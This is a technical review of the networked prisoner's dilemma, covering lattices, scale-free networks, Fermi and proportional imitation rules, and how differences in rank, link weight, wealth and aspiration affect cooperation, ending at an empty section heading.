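# Social, Structural and Reproductive Diversity as Sources of Cooperation in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma

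## The prisoner's dilemma on a network

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. A cooperator gives up some payoff to benefit the partner, while a defector gives up nothing and keeps whatever benefit the partner provides. Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so two players who each pursue their own payoff both defect, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Biologists, economists and physicists use the game to study how cooperation can persist among unrelated individuals who compete with one another. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a long review of the field by Szabó and Fáth, gives the example of hermaphroditic fish that take turns releasing eggs and sperm. Eggs take more resources to produce, so each fish would gain by leaving the eggs to its partner.

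Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players reason about the game. In the models discussed here, each player always cooperates or always defects, and from time to time copies the strategy of someone else, usually someone who has earned more. The same mathematics describes inheritance, with offspring in place of copies. When everyone can meet everyone, defectors take over. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that cooperators can survive if each player interacts only with fixed neighbours on a grid, and their result led to a large literature on games played on networks. The protection that fixed neighbours give cooperators is weak under many copying rules, but it is often much stronger when players differ in rank, number of contacts or how readily others copy them.

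### The payoffs

Two cooperators each earn the reward R, and two defectors each earn the punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Because T > R and P > S, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, but because R > P, both earn less from mutual defection than from mutual cooperation. Models of repeated play usually add the condition 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns exploiting each other than they would by always cooperating.

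Four free numbers are too many to explore by simulation, and most studies reduce them to one. Two reductions recur.

| Outcome for a player | General | Temptation only | Cost and benefit | Cost and benefit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | R | 1 | b − c | 1 |
| Player cooperates, partner defects | S | 0 | −c | −r |
| Player defects, partner cooperates | T | b | b | 1 + r |
| Both defect | P | 0 | 0 | 0 |

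In the "temptation only" form, a defector's payoff against a cooperator is b, which is at least 1. Because P and S are equal, the order T > R > P > S does not hold strictly, and the game is called a "weak" prisoner's dilemma. Szabó and Fáth report that on a lattice it behaves like the strict game with S slightly below zero.

In the cost-and-benefit form, b is instead the benefit that a cooperator provides at a cost c. Dividing all four payoffs by b − c leaves a single parameter, r = c/(b − c), the cost relative to the net gain from mutual cooperation. A cost of 1 and a benefit of 11 give r = 0.1, so T = 1.1 and S = −0.1. This game is harsher for cooperators than the first form with a temptation of 1.1, because a cooperator who meets a defector loses 0.1 instead of earning nothing. Thresholds in r and thresholds in temptation are therefore not interchangeable. From here on, b means the temptation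 except in discussions of costs and benefits.

### Why cooperation dies out without a network

*Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (Nowak, Tarnita and Antal, 2010) uses the well-mixed population, in which any two individuals are equally likely to interact, as its reference point. If a share ρ of such a population cooperates and each player meets z partners at random, a cooperator earns zρ on average and a defector earns zρb. With four partners, half the population cooperating and b = 1.1, a cooperator earns 2 and a defector earns 2.2. The difference shrinks as cooperators become rare, but defectors still earn more as long as any cooperators remain.

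The replicator equation, the standard description of strategies that spread in proportion to their success, turns this into a forecast:

$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = \rho(1-\rho)(P_C - P_D)$$

Here P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The share of cooperators grows only when they earn more than defectors, which never happens. For the cost-and-benefit form of the game, Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, give a cooperator's average payoff per encounter as ρb − c and a defector's as ρb, so defectors always earn c more. Cooperators therefore vanish from any starting mixture, and the average payoff, ρ(b − c), falls to zero.

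Cooperators still die out when players sometimes copy a worse-off partner. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki derived the corresponding equation in *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, and ρ falls to zero at every level of noise. Once the last cooperator has gone, cooperation cannot return, because players who imitate can only adopt a strategy that somebody still uses.

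### The networks

The nodes of the network are players, and each link joins two players who play the game and may copy each other. A player's degree is its number of links. In a regular network every player has the same degree, so the effect of how contacts are arranged can be studied separately from the effect of differences in degree.

The usual starting point is the square lattice, a grid in which each player is linked to the four nearest others. Modellers join opposite edges so that no player sits at a boundary. Some models add the four diagonal neighbours, for a degree of eight. A random regular network keeps four links per player but draws the partners from the whole population. Linked players in it seldom have a neighbour in common, and the network around any one player resembles a branching tree.

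Small-world networks lie between the two. Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz built theirs by starting with a ring, in which players were linked to those nearby, and moving a fraction of the links to random places. Hauert and Szabó instead rewired a square lattice while keeping four links per player. A few long-range links greatly shorten the paths between players. By Szabó and Fáth's approximations, two of a million players are typically about a thousand steps apart on a square lattice and about ten steps apart on a random network of degree four, and rewiring just over 1% of the links brings the distance down to the random level.

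On a scale-free network, the share of players with degree z falls off as z to the power −γ, with γ typically between 2 and 3, so most players have few links while a few hubs have very many. In the best-known model, proposed by Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert, players join one at a time and each links to m existing players, choosing them with probability proportional to the number of links they already have. Early arrivals become hubs, and γ is 3. With m = 2 the average degree is four, the same as on the square lattice, which makes the two networks easy to compare.

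### How players copy one another

After each round, a player adds up the payoffs from all its contacts. An imitation rule then gives the probability that the player copies a neighbour's strategy. Nowak and May used the simplest rule, in which each player copies its highest-earning neighbour, or keeps its own strategy if no neighbour earned more.

Most later work on lattices uses the Fermi rule, which borrows its shape from a formula in statistical physics. Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, introduced it to this game. Player x picks one neighbour y at random and copies y with probability

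$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[(P_x-P_y)/K]}$$

where P_x and P_y are the two payoffs and K is the noise. Take K = 0.1, a player who has earned 2 and a neighbour who has earned 2.1. The exponent is −1, and the player copies with probability 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73 per cent. With the payoffs reversed the probability is 27 per cent, so a small disadvantage leaves a good chance of winning the comparison. Large differences settle the matter. If the neighbour is behind by a full unit, the player copies about once in 22,000 comparisons. Raising K to 0.4 brings the first probability down to 56 per cent, and at very high noise copying becomes a coin toss.

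Proportional imitation leaves out the mistakes. Player x again picks a neighbour y at random, copies only if y has earned more, and does so with probability

$$W = \frac{P_y-P_x}{k_{max}(T-S)}$$

where k_max is the larger of the two degrees. The denominator keeps the probability from exceeding 1. For the same payoffs of 2 and 2.1, on a lattice of degree four with b = 1.05, the chance is 0.1/4.2, or 2.4 per cent, and in the other direction it is zero.

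Neither the Fermi rule nor proportional imitation is always better. Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, recommend the Fermi rule where all players have the same degree and warn against it where degrees vary, because the same noise level K then affects players differently. A hub's total payoff can exceed a neighbour's by dozens of units, and at that scale K = 0.1 adds practically no uncertainty. Proportional imitation avoids this problem but has no parameter for adjusting noise. *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* (2008) compares the common rules and finds that, on regular networks, multiplying all payoffs by a constant alters the Fermi rule but not proportional imitation. Under the Fermi rule, doubling the payoffs is equivalent to halving K.

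Simulations also differ in timing. Under synchronous updating, all players revise their strategies at once, as in generations of annual plants. Under random sequential updating, one randomly chosen player does so at a time. Many of the results below depend on this choice.

### Clusters of cooperators

In Nowak and May's model, each player on a square lattice played its eight neighbours and, in the main version, itself. All players then simultaneously copied the highest scorer in their neighbourhood. Cooperators survived by forming clusters. Those inside a cluster earned the full reward from every neighbour, which made up for what those at the edge lost to defectors.

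Without self-play, a defector on a straight border touches three cooperators and earns 3b. The cooperator opposite earns 5, and the cooperator one row further back earns 8. The defector switches if 5 > 3b, so cooperators advance when b is below 5/3. The border cooperator has a neighbour earning 8, so it switches only if 3b > 8. Between 5/3 and 8/3, a straight border does not move. A three-by-three block of cooperators also survives up to 8/3, because every member touches the one in the middle, which earns 8. *Topological traps in evolutionary games* (2026) examines whether rare, resilient clusters of this kind account for the cooperation that remains at the highest temptations.

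A defector at a corner that juts into cooperators' territory touches five of them and earns 5b, which is more than the 8 earned by a cooperator surrounded by cooperators once b exceeds 8/5. When b is between 8/5 and 5/3, cooperators therefore advance along straight borders while defectors advance at corners, and neither strategy takes over. If players also play against themselves, this range becomes 9/5 to 2. Within it, a single defector in a population of cooperators grows into an ever-changing symmetrical pattern, and *On the geometric structures in evolutionary games on square and triangular lattices* (2018) gives the average share of cooperators in that pattern as 12 ln 2 − 8, or about 32 per cent.

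These results depend heavily on the copying rule. A cooperator on the border keeps cooperating because it copies its highest-scoring neighbour, a cooperator away from the border. The border stays straight because a whole row switches at once. Neither condition holds under the Fermi rule when players revise one at a time.

On a lattice with four neighbours and no self-play, a cooperator at a straight border has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defector opposite touches one cooperator and earns b. When b is just above 1, the cooperator earns far more, and the defector will almost certainly copy it if it compares their payoffs. But every advance roughens the border. The convert has only one cooperating neighbour and earns 1, while the defectors to its left and right now touch two cooperators each and earn 2b. Unless they also convert quickly, the convert goes back to defecting.

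Cooperators lose along rough borders. A cooperator at the corner of a cluster has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2, while a defector in a notch with two cooperating neighbours earns 2b. A diagonal border across the lattice consists entirely of such pairs, so defectors earn more there whenever the temptation b exceeds 1. Interactive simulations on the EvoLudo website also show that clusters expand along straight boundaries but are open to invasion at rugged ones and at corners.

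The copying rule affects how much temptation cooperators can withstand. In the game with eight neighbours and self-play, cooperators still advance at temptations (b) up to 2 when players copy the most successful player in their neighbourhood. Szabó and Tőke used the Fermi rule and one-at-a-time updating in the same game, and cooperators died out before b reached 1.4 at all three noise levels they tried. *Imperfect Imitation Can Enhance Cooperation* (2009) likewise attributes the well-known benefit of lattices to unconditional copying of the best neighbour, and describes the benefit as much smaller under random imitation.

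### The critical temptation

The critical temptation is the value of b above which cooperators die out in a given model. In a well-mixed population it is 1. The table shows how much regular networks of degree four raise it under the Fermi rule.

| Network | Noise K | Updating | Critical temptation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | 0.1 | All at once | 1.01 | Perc and Szolnoki |
| Square lattice | 0.4 | One at a time | 1.073 | Szabó and Fáth |
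| Kagome lattice (triangles sharing corners) | Near 0 | One at a time | 1.5 | Szabó and colleagues |
| Square lattice with self-play | 0.1 | One at a time | 1.847 | Szabó and Tőke |

The first row is the baseline from Perc and Szolnoki's *Social diversity and promotion of cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma game* (2007), a 300 by 300 grid of identical players. A threshold of 1.01 means that cooperation collapses as soon as the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is one per cent higher than the payoff for cooperating with one. Cooperation is similarly fragile in the cost-and-benefit form. Hauert and Szabó found a critical r of 0.0211 on the square lattice at the same noise, with players updating their strategies one at a time, so cooperation needs a benefit about 48 times the cost.

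The last row shows how easy it is to misread these thresholds. Self-play gives every cooperator an extra payoff of 1 and every defector nothing, which raises the threshold sharply to 1.847. Because self-play changes the game, this threshold can't be used to judge how fragile the others are.

The critical temptation also depends on noise. Szabó and colleagues measured it across the whole range of K on the square lattice and found that it peaks near K = 0.32 and falls back to 1 at very low and very high noise. A moderate rate of mistakes therefore helps cooperators on this network. Szabó and Fáth report that at b = 1.03 cooperators survive only when K is between 0.084 and 1.151. That range includes K = 0.1, where Perc and Szolnoki, using synchronous updating, found cooperators already extinct at b = 1.03. So a gain from diversity is meaningful only when measured against a baseline with the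 same update timing, noise and network.

As b approaches its critical value from below, cooperators shrink into scattered colonies that drift, merge, split and sometimes vanish. Their share of the population falls as a power of the distance to the threshold, with an exponent of about 0.58, the same as for a fading epidemic in a simple two-dimensional model of contagion. Near the threshold, small grids are unreliable because the last colony can die out by chance, so Szabó and colleagues used grids of up to 2,000 by 2,000 players.

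Changing the pattern of links can help cooperators even when every player keeps the same degree. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators did better on random regular networks than on the square lattice at K = 0.1, with a small-world network in between. They had expected the opposite, because random links break up neighbourhoods. Triangles in the network help cooperators even more.

When there is almost no noise, the threshold reaches 3/2 on the kagome lattice but falls to 1 on the square lattice, as the table shows. Each player on the kagome lattice belongs to two triangles that share only that player. Suppose all three players in one triangle cooperate, and a defector in the next triangle copies the shared player. The shared player now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. The remaining defector in the second triangle has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b, so it also switches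 to cooperation if 2b < 3. Szabó and colleagues conjecture that cooperation survives at very low noise only where overlapping triangles of this kind span the whole network.

### Three sources of diversity

So far, the players have differed only in strategy. Models that add other differences fall into three groups. Social diversity means differences in rank, payoff, aspiration or personality. Structural diversity means differences in degree, such as between a hub and its many poorly connected neighbours. Reproductive diversity means differences in how readily others copy a player, regardless of what that player earns.

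Two papers published in 2008 use "social diversity" in their titles to mean different things. Perc and Szolnoki mean a permanent random factor that scales each player's payoffs up or down on a lattice where everyone has four neighbours. Francisco Santos and colleagues mean differences in how many contacts players have and how much they contribute to each shared project, which this report calls structural diversity.

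## Differences in social rank and payoff

In Perc and Szolnoki's model, the random factor that scales a player's payoffs represents rank. Rank here means anything outside the game, such as wealth or status, that changes how much a payoff contributes to success. With these differences in rank, cooperators survived at temptations to defect of up to 1.34, compared with 1.01 among identical players.

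### Payoffs scaled by rank

Before a simulation starts, each player i draws a factor ξ_i at random and keeps it to the end. When players i and j meet, every payoff X in their game becomes

$$X' = X(1+\xi), \qquad \xi = \min(\xi_i, \xi_j)$$

Each player i has a multiplier, 1 + ξ_i, and the smaller of two partners' multipliers scales the payoffs of both. If a player with a multiplier of 2 meets one with a multiplier of 0.5, mutual cooperation gives each of them 0.5, and a defector who exploits the other earns 0.5b. Because both partners use the same multiplier, the order of the payoffs stays the same for both. Perc and Szolnoki argue that the higher-ranked player has to adjust to the lower-ranked one, who cannot match larger stakes. They add that using the larger multiplier instead would barely change the results.

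The factors come from one of three distributions, each with an average of zero. With χ a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, they are:

$$\text{uniform: } \xi = a(1-2\chi), \qquad \text{exponential: } \xi = a(-\ln\chi - 1), \qquad \text{power law: } \xi = a\left(\chi^{-1/n} - \tfrac{n}{n-1}\right)$$

The amplitude a runs from 0, where all players are identical, to 1. If a exceeded 1, some multipliers would be negative, and mutual cooperation would then yield a higher payoff than exploitation. Perc and Szolnoki set n = 2 for the power law, which makes the distribution differ most from the exponential.

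With a = 1 and n = 2, the multiplier is χ^(−1/2) − 1. A player who draws χ = 0.01 has a multiplier of 9, and one who draws χ = 0.5 has a multiplier of 0.41. The average multiplier is 1, but three quarters of the population fall below it because they draw χ above 0.25. The largest multiplier among 90,000 players is typically around 300.

The simulations used the same lattice, noise and updating as the baseline with identical players. They ran for 100,000 rounds before measurement began, and the results are averages over 30 sets of random ranks. The table gives the critical temptation at a = 1 and some properties that follow from the formulas.

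| Distribution | Multiplier | Top 1% have at least | Below average | Average stake on a link | Critical temptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity | 1 | 1 | none | 1 | 1.01 |
| Uniform | 2 − 2χ | 1.98 | 50% | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Exponential | −ln χ | 4.6 | 63% | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Power law | χ^(−1/2) − 1 | 9 | 75% | 0.33 | 1.34 |

With each distribution, a larger amplitude raised the threshold. Cooperators also took over the whole lattice across a broad range of temptations and amplitudes, which never happened among identical players.

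The minimum rule lowers the average stake, as the column of average stakes shows. The factors average zero across players, but the smaller of two factors averages below zero across links. Under the power law, the average stake is only a third of its usual value. Under the Fermi rule, this is equivalent to tripling the noise to K = 0.3, close to the level at which cooperators do best. Some of the gain could therefore come from the smaller payoffs, but not a large part, because even near that noise level the threshold among identical players is only about 1.07. The results also hardly depend on whether the smaller or larger factor is used, although the larger would have raised the average stake to 1.67.

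The minimum rule also keeps a high-ranked player's income modest. Under the power law, a cooperator with multiplier m earns an expected m/(1 + m) from each cooperating neighbour. With four such neighbours, it earns 3.6 if m = 9 and 1.2 if m = 0.41, so a multiplier 22 times as large brings only three times the income. Whatever the player's rank, this expected income stays below 4, the amount it would earn if there were no ranks. High-ranked players therefore earn roughly the normal amount, while most others earn far less. The exception is a pair of high-ranked neighbours, who play each other for very large stakes.

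The ranking of the three distributions does not carry over to group games. Perc (2011), in *Does strong heterogeneity promote cooperation by group interactions?*, applied similar multipliers to the public goods game, in which each cooperator pays 1 into a common pot, the pot grows by a fixed factor, and the whole group shares it. A player's multiplier scales only its share of the pot. Without diversity, cooperators on a square lattice survived if the pot grew at least 3.74-fold, and uniform differences of amplitude 1 lowered this threshold to 2.45. Exponential differences gave nearly the same threshold, but fewer cooperators above it and a smaller range of complete cooperation. On a random regular network, that range disappeared.

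Perc also warns that simulations with permanent differences of this kind may record coexistence where one strategy would eventually have won. By chance, some patches of the lattice favour one strategy, and a strategy that is losing elsewhere can persist there for an extremely long time. The boundary beyond which cooperators take over completely is the most vulnerable to this error.

### Leaders and followers

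Perc and Szolnoki attribute the gain to clusters in which low-ranked players follow a high-ranked neighbour. Suppose b is 1.3 and a player with a multiplier of 9 has four neighbours with multipliers of 0.41, two of whom cooperate. The central player earns 0.83 if it cooperates and 1.08 if it defects.

The defector earns more at first, so its neighbours tend to copy it. But each cooperating neighbour that switches takes away half of the defector's initial income. Once both have switched, the defector earns nothing, and any neighbour that still has a cooperator on its other side earns more than it does.

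If the central player cooperates, copying has the opposite effect. The central player's income doubles to 1.66 when its two defecting neighbours also switch to cooperation. If one of the four neighbours later returns to defection, and its only cooperating neighbours are the central player and one other player of unknown rank, it can expect to earn about 0.92. The central player, with three cooperating neighbours left, earns 1.24. At K = 0.1, the defector copies the central player in 96 per cent of comparisons between the two.

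Perc and Szolnoki point out that the same feedback appears around hubs in scale-free networks and around players whose strategies others are more likely to copy. Their evidence for it on the lattice is indirect, since they tested it by changing where the high-ranked players stood and did not track which players copied which.

### Ranks that cluster in space

A high-ranked defector loses its high payoff only if that payoff depends on the low-ranked neighbours who copy it. If it also has a high-ranked cooperator as a neighbour, its payoff stays high even after all its low-ranked neighbours have turned to defection. Clustering high-ranked players together should therefore weaken cooperation.

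Perc and Szolnoki generated uniformly distributed ranks that vary smoothly across the lattice. The correlation between two players' ranks fell exponentially with distance, at a rate set by a correlation length λ. Immediate neighbours' ranks had a correlation of 0.37 at λ = 1 and 0.87 at λ = 7. Without correlation, the critical temptation is 1.20. It fell almost linearly as λ increased, and at large λ it was only slightly higher than among identical players.

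In a smooth landscape neighbours have nearly equal multipliers, so each region behaves much like a population of identical players with its own payoff scale. The population as a whole is as unequal as before, so inequality across the population helps cooperators only if neighbours differ. Perc and Szolnoki ran this test only on the mildest of their three distributions.

Clustering can also help cooperation. Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, divided a lattice into equal numbers of rich and poor sites. A cooperator on a rich site gives its neighbours a larger benefit at the same cost to itself. They measured the chance that a single cooperator's strategy spreads to the whole population. At the largest contrast between sites, grouping the rich sites together raised this chance by about 4 per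 cent on a square lattice and 8 per cent on a ring, while alternating rich and poor sites in a checkerboard pattern lowered it by about 5 per cent.

The two models differ in who gains from a favourable position. In Perc and Szolnoki's model, a high-ranked player earns more. In Kargaran and colleagues' model, a cooperator on a rich site gives more but earns no more, so it does well only if its neighbours are also cooperators on rich sites. Kargaran and colleagues also assumed weak selection, meaning that payoffs only slightly affect who reproduces. Under that assumption, the arrangement of sites barely changed the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperators need, which was about 4 on the square lattice. Grouping the sites had a much larger effect on how fast the population evolved. On the ring, populations often stayed half cooperative for as long as the simulations ran, up to a billion steps.

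### Players who value the same game differently

*Different perceptions of social dilemmas* (Wang, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) introduces a "multigame", in which players assign different payoffs to the same encounter. For example, two drivers who meet in a narrow street both want to avoid a collision, but the one in the expensive new car has more to lose. In the most diverse version, half the players value being exploited at +Δ and the other half at −Δ, instead of the usual 0. The other payoffs are unchanged.

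The first half face a snowdrift game, in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector, and the second half face a strict prisoner's dilemma. The average game is the weak prisoner's dilemma, so any change in the outcome comes from the differences between players.

In a well-mixed population, the differences had no lasting effect, and cooperators died out at every temptation above 1. On a square lattice with K = 0.1 and one-at-a-time updating, cooperators survived greater temptations when Δ was larger. At b = 1.1, their share grew steadily with the fraction of players who gave exploitation a nonzero value. The population's average payoff rose too.

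The corner of a cluster shows why the bonuses and penalties don't cancel out. At b = 1.1, a cooperator there, with two defecting neighbours, earns 2, while a defector earns 2.2. At K = 0.1, the defector therefore copies the cooperator in only 12 per cent of comparisons.

With Δ = 0.2, half the corner cooperators earn 2.4 and the other half earn 1.6. The defector copies the first group in 88 per cent of comparisons and the second in 0.2 per cent. The average is 44 per cent, nearly four times the rate without diversity. The lower payoff only slightly reduces how often the second group is copied, because defectors rarely copied corner cooperators even without diversity.

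The penalty also affects only cooperators with defecting neighbours. A player who receives −Δ when exploited still earns the full 4 when surrounded by cooperators, and gains nothing extra by defecting among defectors. Once in a cooperative cluster, such a player supports cooperation as well as any other member.

Wang and colleagues measured the direction of copying, which Perc and Szolnoki had only inferred. Players with −Δ copied players with +Δ more often than the reverse, and cooperation rose only where this imbalance was substantial. At Δ = 0.2, cooperation among the −Δ players was higher than in a population where everyone valued exploitation at zero. Cooperation thus spread from the +Δ players, who found it easier to cooperate, to the −Δ players.

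A small group of players is enough to start the process. Wang and colleagues used a scale-free network and divided payoffs by degree to cancel the advantage of having many contacts. They gave only the best-connected 2 per cent of players a value of +Δ, and gave everyone else −0.02Δ to keep the average at zero. With Δ = 0.8, cooperators survived at almost every temptation value the study tested.

Permanent differences increase cooperation more than temporary ones. When players drew +Δ or −Δ afresh for every encounter, cooperation still increased, but by less, because influential cooperators emerged only briefly. Amaral, Wardil and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary mixed games in structured populations*, studied random draws of this kind on lattices, random networks and scale-free networks at K = 0.3. Only the payoff for being exploited varied between encounters, and it was either ΔS above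 or ΔS below its average. When ΔS was below 0.2, the population behaved as if everyone played the average game. Larger values raised the share of cooperators by up to 0.15 on scale-free networks with normalised payoffs and by almost 0.3 on random networks. On a square lattice with synchronous updating and a temptation of 1.04, cooperators who would have died out in the average game survived at some values of ΔS between 0.2 and 0.6.

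The lack of any effect below 0.2 probably has two causes. A player's fresh draws partly cancel out over its four encounters, and at K = 0.3 the copying formula is nearly a straight line over small payoff differences, so good and bad draws offset each other. Amaral and colleagues attribute the gain from larger differences to players who happen to draw the snowdrift game more often for a while and start small islands of cooperation. An unlucky run of prisoner's dilemmas does not start islands of defection in the same way.

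The effect of varying payoffs also depends on which payoffs vary. *Heterogeneity in evolutionary games* (Amaral and Javarone, 2020) adds random amounts, averaging zero, to the payoffs in every encounter on a square lattice with noise K = 0.1. Without these changes, cooperators died out at a temptation of 1.04. Large changes to the reward and the punishment, which players receive when they choose the same strategy, helped cooperators the most. Changes to the temptation and the sucker's payoff had a much weaker effect, and they reduced cooperation for temptations between 0.9 and 1, where exploiting a cooperator earns no more than mutual cooperation. At high noise, changes to the temptation and the sucker's payoff helped the most instead.

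Amaral and Javarone offer the intuition that clusters of cooperators can benefit from a chance increase in the reward, while groups of defectors cannot. They call the harm from the second kind of change unexpected. All these effects appeared near the temptation value at which cooperation collapses. Further from that value, the average payoffs determined the outcome.

### Unequal links

Both partners in Perc and Szolnoki's model use the smaller of their two multipliers, so one can also treat it as the weight of the link between them. Some players then have more total link weight than others, and a single player can have both strong and weak links.

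Iwata and Akiyama (2015), in *Heterogeneity of link weight and the evolution of cooperation*, isolated the second kind. They note that earlier work had mixed the two kinds. One example is a study by Ma and colleagues, in which link weights on a square lattice helped cooperators most when the weights followed a power law. In Iwata and Akiyama's model, 10,000 players stand on a ring. Each has a strong link of weight 1 + d to one neighbour and a weak link of weight 1 − d to the other, so the total link weight is the same for every player. All players update at once, each copying the highest earner among itself and its two neighbours.

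Suppose that a strongly linked pair of cooperators stands next to a strongly linked pair of defectors, with a weak link between the pairs. The cooperator at the border earns 1 + d from its partner, and the defector opposite earns b(1 − d) from the cooperator. The defector switches if 1 + d exceeds b(1 − d), which means

$$d > \frac{b-1}{b+1}$$

Strong links thus let cooperators earn more from each other than a defector can take across a weak link. The danger comes when a strong link connects a cooperator to a defector. If the defector's other neighbour also defects, it earns b(1 + d). The cooperator will copy it unless the cooperator's other neighbour, who cooperates with players on both sides and earns 2, does better. Cooperation holds if

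$$d < \frac{2}{b} - 1$$

At b = 1.2, both conditions hold when d is between 0.09 and 0.67, and cooperation in the simulations was highest in that range, so moderate inequality is best for cooperation. Cooperation changes in steps as d crosses each limit. Both conditions can hold at once only when the temptation b is below about 1.62. At b = 1.8, cooperation fell below its level on a ring with equal links as d passed 0.11, then rose above that level once d passed 0.29. These values of b are not comparable with those on Perc and Szolnoki's lattice, because players here copy the best neighbour without error.

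On networks where players differ in degree, the placement of strong links affects cooperation. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, found that cooperators do better when link weights fall with degree, so that ties are stronger among players with few contacts and weaker between hubs. With such weights, cooperators were more likely to take over networks with unequal degrees than networks with equal degrees, even though unequal degrees usually hinder cooperators under the study's copying rule. They tested the pattern on 30,000 random networks and 13 networks from real data.

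### From social rank to the distribution of wealth

Perc and Szolnoki's simulations show that among players who copy their neighbours on a lattice, permanent and randomly scattered differences in payoff scale help cooperators survive. The most skewed of the three distributions they tried helped most. These results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that the distribution of wealth plays a crucial role in the evolution of cooperation among egoistic individuals.

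People can gain or lose wealth through their own dealings, but a player's rank in the model is assigned at random and never changes. Neither cooperating nor being exploited therefore affects how rich a player is in later rounds. Perc and Szolnoki suggest studying how wealth and cooperation develop together.

In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2010) modelled players on a square lattice who accumulate their payoffs as wealth. Each pair stakes a fixed fraction of the poorer partner's wealth, and each player then copies whichever neighbour gained the most in that round.

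At first, defectors exploit the cooperators around them and cooperation almost disappears. Only cooperators who began deep inside a cluster survive, and by then they have built up considerable wealth. They play one another for large stakes but lose little to defectors, because the defectors are poor. In time they take over nearly the whole lattice, except under the harshest prisoner's dilemma payoffs. Cooperation does better in larger populations because they are more likely to contain at least one cluster that survives the early rounds.

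Wealth in this model becomes extremely unequal, but Chadefaux and Helbing warn against reading the result as a case for more inequality, because additional inequality brings diminishing gains and could become harmful. Cooperators benefit from being able to build on earlier success.

Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, added copying errors to this model and analyzed it mathematically on a ring. A cooperator pays a cost c to give a benefit of 1. Without wealth, cooperators win if c is below 0.5, and adding wealth raises this limit to about 0.695 at the main settings.

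When c is above 0.5, the border between cooperators and defectors at first moves into the cooperators' territory. But cooperators grow richer every round and persistent defectors do not, so a gap in wealth opens at the border. The border reverses once each player near it is 1/(2(1 − c)) times as rich as the next player towards the defectors. At c = 0.68 this factor is 1.56. In the simulations a cooperator's wealth grows by about 2.6 per cent per round, so the border must stay in one place for about 18 rounds for the gap to become large enough. Below the limit, the border slows almost to a stop, and the gap then widens rapidly.

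On a ring, noise favours cooperators because copying errors make the border between cooperators and defectors stay in place longer, which gives the wealth gap between them more time to grow. On a square lattice, errors also break up clusters, so a moderate level of noise is best for cooperation. Cooperators on the lattice still recovered from early losses at c = 0.45, whereas without wealth the limit at high noise is c = 0.25.

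These models suggest that whether concentrated wealth helps or hurts cooperation depends on how players acquired it, which can't be inferred from the distribution of wealth alone. When ranks were assigned by lottery, placing high-ranked players side by side removed nearly all of the benefit to cooperation. In the models with earned wealth, rich players also live next to each other, but cooperation flourishes because the rich are the cooperators.

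The conclusion also depends on players copying one another. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) compares two families of rules for updating strategies in well-mixed populations whose members differ in their payoffs. Under the first, which includes the Fermi rule, players look at what others earn. Under the second, they compare their own payoff with a target or with what they would earn by switching. Rules of the first family limit how often players cooperate, and rules of the second can exceed that limit, as they do in the public goods game with unequal contributions. Foster and colleagues argue that the second family suits unequal populations better, because a strategy that earns a rich player more may not do the same for a poorer player who copies it.

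Cooperators in the lattice prisoner's dilemma would do worse if players calculated their own payoffs instead of imitating successful neighbours. A defector with at least one cooperating neighbour always earns less in the next round if it alone switches to cooperation, whatever its rank. A low-ranked defector would therefore never follow a high-ranked cooperator, and the clusters that raise the critical temptation to 1.34 would not form. Experiments are needed to test whether people imitate successful neighbours in this way.

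## Differences in aspiration

Modellers use "aspiration" in two senses. In some models, a player's aspiration affects which neighbour it considers copying, so ambitious players look to their most successful neighbours and others look to any neighbour. In other models, an aspiration is a target payoff, and a player who earns less than the target is dissatisfied and may change strategy. Players in the first kind of model always compare themselves with others, while many in the second kind ignore what others earn. Whether differences in aspiration matter depends largely on which sense a model uses.

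### Choosing whom to copy

In most models that use the Fermi rule, a player picks a neighbour at random and then compares payoffs to decide whether to copy it. Wang and Perc (2010), in *Aspiring to the fittest and promotion of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma*, changed only the first step. A player picks neighbour y, who has earned P_y, with probability

$$\Pi_y = \frac{e^{uP_y}}{\sum_z e^{uP_z}}$$

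where the sum runs over all the player's neighbours. At u = 0 the choice is random. A positive u favours high earners and a negative u favours low earners. If four neighbours have earned 4, 2, 1 and 1, a player with u = 1 picks them with probabilities of about 81, 11, 4 and 4 per cent. When u is very large and noise is close to zero, players copy their best neighbour, as in Nowak and May's model.

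Every player in that model has the same u. In *Heterogeneous Aspirations Promote Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Perc and Wang (2010) let u differ between players. A randomly chosen share v of the players uses a positive u, and the rest pick a neighbour at random. Players keep their type throughout a simulation.

The paper describes this rule inconsistently. In the text, u belongs to the player who is choosing, but the exponent in the formula has the index of the neighbour who might be copied, in both the published version and the preprint. Suppose that, in the example above, the neighbour earning 4 is the only one of the four without a preference for high earners. Taken literally, the formula gives this neighbour a 7 per cent chance of being picked and the neighbour earning 2 a 53 per cent chance. A preference for high earners would then make a player more likely to be copied,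 which is a difference in reproduction rather than in aspiration.

The version in the text is almost certainly the intended one, because it matches the paper's stated purpose and its description of the two types. Both versions give the same result when all players share one u, so the discrepancy affects only mixed populations, which the claim in the paper's title depends on.

### How much cooperation survives

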